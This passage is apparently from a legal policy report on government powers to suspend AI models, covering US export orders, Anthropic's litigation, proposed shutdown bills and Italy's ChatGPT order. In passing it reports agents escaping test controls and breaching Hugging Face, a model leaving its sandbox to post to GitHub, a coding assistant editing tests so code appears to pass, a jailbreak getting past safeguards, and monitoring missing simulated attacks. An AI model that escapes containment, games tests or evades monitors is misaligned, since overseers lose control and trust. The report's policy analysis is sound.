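Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, covers military-intelligence uses and users from specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The Harvard Law Review finds it odd that Lutnick used a rule about those countries to support an order against all foreign nationals. Officials could reply that a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to open an account under its own name.

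The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), fits the breadth of the order better. It allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and mentions informing a person that an export needs a licence. But it applies to technologies the government has identified through a process that includes several departments and a public comment period. Kessler told the House in July that no other department had formally reviewed the order. Unless an earlier identification already covered such models, officials seem to have skipped that process.

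The letter covered "sending or taking" the models out of the United States and their "release" to a foreign national. The second part relies on the deemed-export rule, which covers only the release of "technology" or source code. The government therefore has to show that a user who receives an answer has received controlled technology.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The government's case is strongest for the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights has the technology, so a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works with them directly is probably receiving a deemed export. Ordinary users don't have access to the weights, so the government needs another legal theory to cover them.

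Rozenshtein suggests treating some of the model's answers as exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, such as certain software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 told a user how to build such software, that answer could qualify as technology. A summary of a lease would not. The government could therefore justify blocking all foreign use only as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. That argument would again raise the dispute over Amazon's bypass. The letter also named the models without mentioning particular outputs.

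A third theory relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, copy its models' abilities this way. On this view, access to a model lets users gradually obtain what the export rules are meant to protect.

The opposing case relies mostly on the department's own rules. In 2016 the department explained that a release must actually reveal the underlying technology, and that potential access is not enough. It has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. It also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, recover the source code from it. The Harvard Law Review reasons that if this possibility does not make object code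 a deemed export, the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answer a deemed export either.

Congress's behaviour is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein reads this as a sign that current law does not cover such use, but a government lawyer could say that the House only wanted to remove doubt.

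The critics' reading is more convincing for ordinary use. The government's reading would also have broad effects inside American offices. Greenberg Traurig warns that a firm could need controls wherever a foreign employee uses an internal tool that calls the model in the background. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, adds that the regulations cover sending a file but are an awkward fit for a model that responds in real time, and that officials are settling the question through enforcement instead of rulemaking.

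### What review the export statute leaves

A company that thinks a federal agency has acted unreasonably normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside "arbitrary and capricious" decisions. The Export Control Reform Act blocks such suits over the department's export functions. Its *Administrative procedure* section in the U.S. Code (2024), 50 U.S.C. 4821, exempts those functions from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of Title 5. Those sections require agencies to invite comments on new rules, set procedures for formal hearings, limit agency sanctions, and provide for judicial review. The 1979 Export Administration Act also had an exemption from judicial review, and the National Academies described it as the only major export control statute of its time that did.

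The two exceptions in section 4821 concern penalties, including those under the law against foreign boycotts. The department can impose a civil fine only after a hearing on the record. Anthropic obeyed Lutnick, so it got no hearing. It could have obtained one by defying him, but it would have risked criminal prosecution.

Even when a statute limits judicial review, a company can still bring two kinds of claim. It can argue that officials denied it due process or punished it for its speech, because courts require very clear language from Congress before they will treat a statute as barring constitutional claims. It can also argue that officials exceeded their powers, but that claim is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington,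 required the company to show that the department had plainly exceeded its authority and violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition. The company failed to win an injunction.

A challenge to the June order would have difficulty meeting that test. The argument that remote access is not an export may well be right, but the department has never had to settle the point for AI models, and a mistake on an unsettled question is seldom a plain violation. The failure to use the identification process in section 4817 would be a stronger ground for challenge. A judge would be unlikely to review the most important factual dispute, whether Amazon's bypass gave anyone added capability, because an agency that misjudges the evidence has not necessarily exceeded its powers.

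### A customer sues

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the complaint as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion argued that it could not regain competitive ground lost during a suspension. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime.

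Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and alleged that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main American sanctions law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The APA claim faced the exemption in section 4821. Legion argued that Fable 5 was among the "informational materials" that the sanctions law protects from control, but Lutnick had not relied on that law. Legion's best statutory claim was under the Export Control Reform Act, and it included the argument that no existing export classification covers hosted models.

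To have standing in a federal court, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably repair. Anthropic had switched off Legion's access, so the government could argue that Legion was suing the wrong party. Legion answered in its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had complied under threat of enforcement. This was a good answer for Legion because the order expressly prohibited the Canadian developers' access. A customer with only American staff would have had more trouble making that argument, since Lutnick's letter formally left Anthropic free to serve Americans. Even with standing, Legion would have struggled to claim due process for itself, for the same reason as the nursing home residents in *O'Bannon*.

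Anthropic did not join the suit. When asked about it, the company pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership". Unlike Legion, Anthropic was then negotiating with the only officials who could quickly restore its models, and a lawsuit might have damaged their goodwill.

Legion dropped the case after access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) shows that the firm had represented Legion, so its criticism of the June order comes from an interested party. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". "Without evidence" is an overstatement because officials had Amazon's report, but the case ended before any judge examined how good that evidence was.

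If Legion had continued, the government would probably have asked the court to dismiss the case as moot, meaning that nothing was left to decide. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an exporter's appeal on that ground and vacated the lower court's judgment after the State Department ended its policy of refusing the company licences. Legion could fairly have replied by citing *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let a man continue his suit after the government took him off the No Fly List, because officials had not shown that they would keep him off it. Lutnick had expressly kept the power to reimpose the controls on Anthropic. Still, a small customer has little reason to keep paying lawyers once its software works again.

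### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic did go to court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. That decision was a procurement exclusion and took no model off the market, but unlike the June order, it led to two judicial opinions on how much evidence, notice and urgency a security order against an AI company needs.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the events. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors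 to do any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. The notice set no end date for the designation and gave the company thirty days to appeal to the department.

Hegseth used two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets him exclude a supplier from national security systems if there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. Officials must consult procurement staff, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain to Congress what alternatives they considered, but they do not have to notify the supplier beforehand. The California court presumed that Congress left out this requirement because most of the hostile suppliers it had in mind would be foreign and have no due process rights.

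The other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". It requires an agency to give a supplier notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. In that case, the agency must provide both as soon as practicable afterward. A supplier can challenge the exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit, so on 9 March Anthropic filed one case there and another in California.

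The two courts ruled in opposite ways on interim relief. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked all the measures before her. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to stay the section 4713 exclusion. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the judges said that what counts as urgent enough to justify the shortened procedure is a "novel and difficult" question. They thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them as weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military procurement during a war. A developer seeking a stay of a model suspension would face a similar comparison.

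### The California ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, a post Michael did not hold.

The main concern in the memo was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the Pentagon tested each model before use. The government offered nothing to contradict this and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could try that, and that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version,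 so there was no emergency.

The judge therefore held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply before the designation. Applying the *Mathews* balancing test, she found a serious risk of error because the government had misunderstood the technology in ways Anthropic could easily have corrected. She also found that officials had shown no need for haste, and that secrecy did not justify withholding notice, since they later filed the entire record on the court's public docket.

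Lin also found that the security rationale was a pretext and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo cited Anthropic's hostility in the press as a reason the risk had grown. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government's readiness to sign a new contract is hard to explain, because it told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Without that claim, the email would be weaker evidence of pretext, since a deal would have settled a concern that was only about the contract terms.

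The judge cancelled the designation and ordered an injunction, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agrees with her that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, but objects that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case.

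### The appeals ruling

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. These restrictions had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once, and a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

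Lin had considered what appear to be some of the same incidents and found little of concern in them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had met refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the operation, but Amodei confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Lin required the government to have some reason to expect covert sabotage, while the appeals court accepted doubt about whether the product would perform. Part of the difference comes from the wording of the two statutes, since only the one Lin applied required an "adversary".

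The wording cannot explain why the courts disagreed about the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then giving it a fair opportunity to contest them. That process was slow, with Anthropic informing the court on 4 June, three months after the designation, that it had received the decision on reconsideration. On speech, the majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI.

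The majority is right that an army need not depend on software whose maker rules out some of its uses, but that is a reason to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin's reasoning on pretext is more convincing because it accounts for the order of events and the government's abandonment of its main technical claim.

Judge Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not ruled on the request by mid-November. The appeals ruling does not bind the courts in California, where the government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold pending that ruling.

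### Reviewing a suspension under export law

A judge reviewing another order like the one in June would have fewer grounds for review than either of these courts had. Both supply-chain statutes require a written finding that no less intrusive measure would suffice, but an "is informed" letter needs no such finding. Without the APA, a court also could not strike the letter down merely because the supporting memo gave too little justification.

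A developer would have to rely mainly on its constitutional claims. If it alleged retaliation, it could offer evidence from outside the agency's file, as Anthropic did in California. For the June order, that evidence might include Hegseth's celebration and the lack of similar controls on comparable models. Officials could respond with Amazon's report, a specific technical finding of a kind they lacked in the Pentagon case. A due process claim would face an old rule that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, although Anthropic also lost its American sales.

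Even if a company proves that it received inadequate notice, a court might leave the suspension in place. Lin's opinion describes *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, in which the D.C. Circuit held in August 2026 that the Pentagon should have given a lidar maker the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before labelling it a Chinese military company. The court sent the matter back to the Pentagon but did not remove the label.

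Litigation is also slow compared with a suspension. Fable 5 was offline for nineteen days. Lin acted fast, but her first injunction still came seventeen days after Anthropic sued, and the D.C. Circuit took thirty days to refuse a stay.

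## The AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's proposed blocking power

A court challenge to the June order would have had few grounds, mainly because Lutnick relied on a law that Congress wrote for exports. Congress could instead pass a law that sets out a procedure for suspending AI models. Members of the House introduced two such bills on 23 July 2026, and Anthropic had published its own proposal in June. Both bills were still before House committees at the end of November.

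### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), ten days before Lutnick's letter. The order gave agencies sixty days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The NSA director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to thirty days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and officials may help choose those partners.

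The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Lutnick's licence requirement did not formally contradict this, because the disclaimer covers only that section and the order preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Anthropic could not have enforced the disclaimer, since the order creates no rights against the government. Still, a developer reading the order in early June could reasonably have expected the administration to settle safety concerns cooperatively before a launch. The order has no procedure for a model that is already public.

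### Which models H.R. 9917 covers

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to keep a working means of stopping their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917.

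The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. It covers a company only if the company offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial services are exempt. A company that only publishes its weights for download also seems to fall outside the bill, since a download is not much like a hosted service.

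The revenue test may leave out new models. If "such technology" means the particular system, a model launched in June has no revenue from the year before, and CISA could not act against it until January at the earliest. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) describes the test this way. On a looser reading, income from the company's older models would count too. That reading suits the bill's purpose better, but a company facing a shutdown would argue for the strict one. CISA could settle which reading applies, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within ninety days and then every year.

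### What counts as an incident

CISA may issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
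- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws.

Most emergency powers depend on imminent harm, but the bill's power depends on an incident that has already happened. It could be used in response to an incident that ended last week, but not a credible warning, however alarming. The bill mentions "credible risk" only in the part about the rules CISA would write for companies' shutdown systems.

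The loss-of-control category has no minimum level of harm. If a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a failing program and the assistant edits the test so that the program appears to pass, it has pursued a goal nobody intended, and the bill's wording arguably covers that. No sensible official would shut down a model over this, but the bill relies on officials' judgment to prevent it.

### What an order would require

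The secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before acting. The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and it can range from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system.

This proportionality rule gives a company a basis for contesting an order, but it is weaker than the test in the supply-chain statutes, which requires officials to find that a narrower order would fail. Under the bill, officials would weigh the order against the incident and could ignore the losses of a hospital that depends on the model. When CISA writes its general rules, it must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and gentler measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. The bill does not say that the secretary must consider that risk or those measures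 in an emergency.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic record of how the system has run. This protects the company as well as the government because, unlike the owner of the destroyed poultry in Chicago, the company can rerun the disputed behaviour for a judge and later restore the same model. The company must also notify operators and users, as far as practicable, of the order and how it may affect them. Anthropic's customers had no right to such notice in June. CISA would then verify the shutdown by audit or inspection.

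The secretary must send Congress a report on the incident, the determination behind the order, the actions ordered and the company concerned. The bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require the secretary to publish it or show it to the company.

Violations carry fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if they breach the emergency provisions. Officials may impose these fines only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. As under export law, only a company that disobeyed could get that hearing.

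### The appeal and its gaps

The company has 48 hours after the order to petition the secretary for reconsideration, but the petition does not stay the order. The secretary must decide within five days of the petition, or the petition counts as refused. Aviation law has similar 48-hour and five-day limits. The company may also petition the D.C. Circuit for review within sixty days of the order.

A company would therefore have an answer, or a deemed refusal, within a week. That is much better than the open-ended negotiation in June. However, the officials who issued the order would also decide the petition, and they could refuse it by doing nothing. A deemed refusal stops them from delaying the case indefinitely, but it leaves the judges without an explanation of why the company's objections failed.

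The D.C. Circuit would have no deadline for ruling, though it could probably grant a stay under its ordinary powers. Unlike export law, the bill contains no exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, so the court could presumably strike down an arbitrary order. For a developer, that power may be the bill's greatest improvement on the June procedure.

The text has four serious omissions. It sets no standard of proof, so CISA could "determine" that an incident occurred based on one unconfirmed report. It does not require the secretary to give the company written reasons, although the company has only two days to respond. It sets no expiry date for the order. It also has no restoration procedure, so a company that repaired its model after the first 48 hours would have no right to a new decision from CISA.

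The Constitution would probably fill the second gap, since even the appeals court that ruled against Anthropic expected the government to give its reasons promptly. The lack of an expiry date in H.R. 9917 matters more, because delay would work against the company. The mining law in *Hodel* had an expiry date, so delay worked against the government.

### Applying the bill to the June jailbreak

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu presented the bill as an answer to both of the summer's AI incidents. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), the office wrote that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the bill probably would not have authorised that shutdown.

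Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while stress-testing Fable 5, and the bill excludes structured testing. Even without that exclusion, the jailbreak would be hard to classify as a covered incident. Nobody died, and nobody reported damage of $100 million. The model was also doing what its user asked, not pursuing goals of its own. A government lawyer could argue that helping with an exploit was a goal Anthropic had not intended, but by that argument every jailbreak would count as a loss of control.

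If criminals had used the technique to cause a large blackout, an order would have been possible afterward. The bill's sponsors may have wanted to prevent orders based on laboratory findings alone. If so, the Commerce Department would keep using export law for jailbreaks, because H.R. 9917 leaves that power in place.

### Applying it to the Hugging Face breach

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Broadband Breakfast, the breach began in an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the agents escaped their intended controls and worked together to compromise the platform's systems. Lieu's office identified the model as GPT-5.6 Sol, while Roll Call reported that OpenAI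 had not released the model involved. Both accounts could be right if the evaluation used more than one model.

A day earlier, OpenAI had described pausing another unreleased model after it left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but said no company could solve AI safety by working in secret.

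The bill's testing exclusion may exclude a breach by escaped AI agents, even though the bill's title brings such an event to mind. OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of a structured test. CISA could answer that, for legal purposes, the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment and entered another company's computers. CISA's reading is better because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test. But the bill requires a controlled environment only in its definition of red-teaming and does not define "other structured testing".

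If OpenAI had not released the model, CISA would face another obstacle, because the bill covers systems that a company makes available to third parties. If one of the models was also on sale, CISA might shut down the public version over something an internal version did under very different conditions. The proportionality rule should prevent that unless the public version posed a similar danger.

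The published text has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The breach may have given the sponsors a reason to introduce the bill quickly, but they apparently wrote the testing exclusion without the breach in mind. They could fix the exclusion by limiting it to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

### The rival FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on the same day. Most of the bill concerns safety reports and outside audits, but section 8 gives the Commerce Secretary a far more detailed suspension power.

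The secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It would have to do so by helping with certain weapons, acting without meaningful human oversight or evading control. The power extends to development and internal use, so it would cover OpenAI's unreleased model. The Hugging Face breach did not cause harm on that scale, but officials could cite it as evidence of what the model might do next.

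A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The company must first get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger is too imminent for this, the secretary must explain that in writing. The order lasts at most 45 days, and officials cannot issue another on the same facts. A final order requires written findings, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on new findings.

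Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once the company meets them or the imminent danger has passed. A company can apply to have an order lifted at any time and must get an answer within fourteen days. H.R. 9917 has no such procedure, and Anthropic had none in June.

The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must hold it and decide within thirty days of the request. The government must disclose all the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But the secretary may choose the hearing officer, and no court may review a provisional order until a final one replaces it. The only exception is a claim that the law itself or the secretary's powers under it are unconstitutional. A company claiming that officials had used a valid law to punish its speech might therefore have to wait for a final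 order before going to court. A suspension as long as Fable 5's could begin and end before any judge could examine the evidence.

For the largest developers, the bill also provides something like the grand jury in *Mallen*. These developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours of determining that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Such a finding would be better evidence than a rival's phone call, although the secretary could act without a finding.

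The dispute over Amazon's jailbreak would be hard to resolve under this bill. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers assistance with a weapon only if it is "not publicly available", which supports Anthropic's argument that other public models could do the same work. But the definition's exception for public information covers only information available from "a source other than a foundation model", so officials could argue that the capabilities of competing models don't count. Congress should decide whether they do.

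The FRONTIER Act would also be the only lawful way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would block some uses of export law, though perhaps not Lutnick's letter, whose stated ground was diversion to foreign military intelligence. H.R. 9917 is better on notice to users, which section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does not require.

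### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic wants the government to have more power over its models than current law provides. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that the government should block or reverse their release if they fail high safety standards. He would limit this power to four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. He also asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

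Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers whose models take more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test their models for the four risks, publish the results and hire independent evaluators.

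An agency would review the published reports. It could act if the developer has not completed the required reports or evaluations, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or if the evaluator had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer, in its own risk assessment, or the independent evaluator finds that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with its safeguards. For any of these violations, the agency could seek fines or a ban on new deployments until the developer corrects the violation. "In extreme cases" it could seek limits on models already in use.

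Anthropic offers legislators several optional safeguards, which they can combine. The agency might have to sue for any remedy instead of imposing it. If catastrophe were imminent, it could act provisionally, but the measure would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency could not rely on its own view of the risk, and it would have to treat equally capable models alike. Developers could challenge any remedy in an expedited court case.

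The provisional measure is the best idea in the framework, because the government would have to persuade a judge to keep the model offline. But Anthropic does not specify how long the measure would last, the standard of proof, or most of the restoration procedure. It acknowledges that the subject is difficult and describes these provisions as a range of possible approaches.

Anthropic would be one of the first companies subject to these rules, and some of the limits work in its favour. Because the agency could not use its own risk assessment, it would depend on reports from developers and from evaluators whom developers normally hire. The framework recognises that companies may shop for a lenient evaluator and suggests rating evaluators and assigning them at random. But government testers who found a grave danger would still have to wait for someone else to confirm it.

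In June, that rule would have stopped the Commerce Department from acting on Amazon's report alone. An evaluator could have checked the jailbreak within days. That delay would have been reasonable for the flaw Amazon demonstrated but dangerous for a worse one. Congress could keep outside confirmation and reduce the danger by letting the agency pause a model for a few days while the evaluator works.

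### Objections to a shutdown power

The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that a compulsory off switch is a weakness that attackers will find. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device with built-in government access that the NSA developed in 1993. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit that access. The article warns that banks, power grids and water systems will soon depend on AI agents, so anyone who took over the switch could disrupt all of them.

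The comparison is only partly fair. H.R. 9917 would give the government no access of its own, and the operator of a hosted model can already turn it off, as Anthropic did within hours. The bill would mainly require companies to keep that ability. It would add risk if companies built a new central mechanism to comply, especially one that worked inside customers' systems. CISA should have to consider this risk when it writes the rules.

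CyberScoop also doubts that foreign governments would rely on American AI agents that Washington can switch off. Since June, those governments have known that Washington can already do this under existing law. A statute with published grounds for suspension and a court to enforce them could make the risk easier to judge, although H.R. 9917 in its present form would not reassure them much. CyberScoop's other complaints, about CISA's discretion and the use of revenue and computing power to measure danger, are stronger, but better drafting could address both.

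Other critics doubt that the danger is real or that a switch would work. The opening of the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) attributes the bill to science-fiction scenarios, a claim that is harder to defend after the Hugging Face breach. The doubt about whether a switch would work is more serious. Axios notes that powerful systems run on many computers, with no single plug to pull. Someone also has to notice the problem first. When Anthropic tested its monitoring against forty simulated attacks, running each ten times, the monitoring missed half of the attacks in every run and caught only eight in every run.

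Companies can also act faster than any agency. OpenAI now tells its responders to pause a suspicious agent unless they can establish within thirty minutes that the alarm was false. H.R. 9917 gives a company fifteen days to report an incident, so CISA might easily learn of an emergency only after it was over. A government order would be most useful when a company refuses to act or disputes the danger, which is also when a fair procedure matters most.

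Supporters reply that no law currently guarantees that developers can stop their own systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, said "brakes are the reason cars go fast". Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is good evidence that the idea is popular, but voters can support it without having any view on how long the government should be able to keep a system shut down.

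### Where the bills stand

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, which may help the bill in the next Congress if it fails in this one.

The FRONTIER Act went to two other committees. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face breach (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline that would let states keep stricter AI laws. The original bill had conflicted with Lieu's position on this point. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no new bill text had followed.

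## Italy's ChatGPT order and the EU AI Act

European authorities already have statutory powers of suspension, while the American bills are still in committee. Italy has used one such power under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. On 30 March 2023, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT went offline there for about four weeks. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also allowed the European Commission to act against the model underlying a chatbot.

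### An order with one signature

On 20 March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI later confirmed that strangers might also have seen subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. The Garante read about the leak in the press and opened an investigation, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

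Ten days after the leak, the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone. A panel of four normally takes such decisions, but the Garante's internal rules let the president act when a matter is too urgent to wait for the panel to meet. His order lapses unless the panel ratifies it at its next meeting, which must take place within thirty days. Il Foglio (2023) described the decision as the first of its kind.

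In the order, Garante Privacy (2023) made four complaints. OpenAI did not tell users, or others whose data it had collected, what it did with the data. It had no proper legal basis for training its models on personal data. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, so children under 13, whom its terms excluded, could receive unsuitable answers.

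The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. The company had twenty days to explain what it had done to comply and to answer the complaints, and as a foreign company it had sixty days to appeal in court. Disobeying the order was punishable by fines and, under Italian law, by three months to two years in prison.

OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. Stanzione had not ordered it to switch the service off, but OpenAI blocked access because ChatGPT can hardly answer a user in Italy without processing that person's data. OpenAI could limit its shutdown to one country, unlike Anthropic in June 2026, because the Italian order depended on where people were, not on their nationality.

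The order gives no reason why the matter could not wait for the panel. The lawyer Carlo Blengino made this criticism within days, in a mailing-list message quoted by Benedetto (2023). His criticism was fair, since ChatGPT had been public for four months and nothing in the order suggests that any of the four faults was new. The leak was recent, but the order did not mention it. The panel's four members could probably have met by video within a day or two. The best defence of Stanzione is that millions of people, including children, were taking up ChatGPT, and that the panel would soon have to approve or drop his decision anyway.

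### Nine conditions for coming back

OpenAI emailed the Garante on 3 April to offer a meeting. Its top managers spoke to the full panel by video on 5 April, and on 6 and 7 April the company sent letters offering to cooperate and asking the Garante to lift the order. The panel ratified the order on 8 April. OpenAI had therefore put its case to all four panel members within six days of the order and before they voted. Stanzione was the only one of the four who had signed the original order.

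On 11 April, the panel published its terms in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had until 30 April to meet the first seven conditions:

1. publish a notice explaining how it used personal data to train its models and what rights people had;
2. give people in Italy, including those who did not use ChatGPT, a way to object to this use of their data;
3. give them a way to have false information about themselves corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased;
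4. show users the notice before they registered, or when existing users first returned;
5. stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
6. let users opt out of such training if it chose legitimate interest, a GDPR ground that does not require consent;
7. ask everyone connecting from Italy for their age and turn away minors on the basis of the answer.

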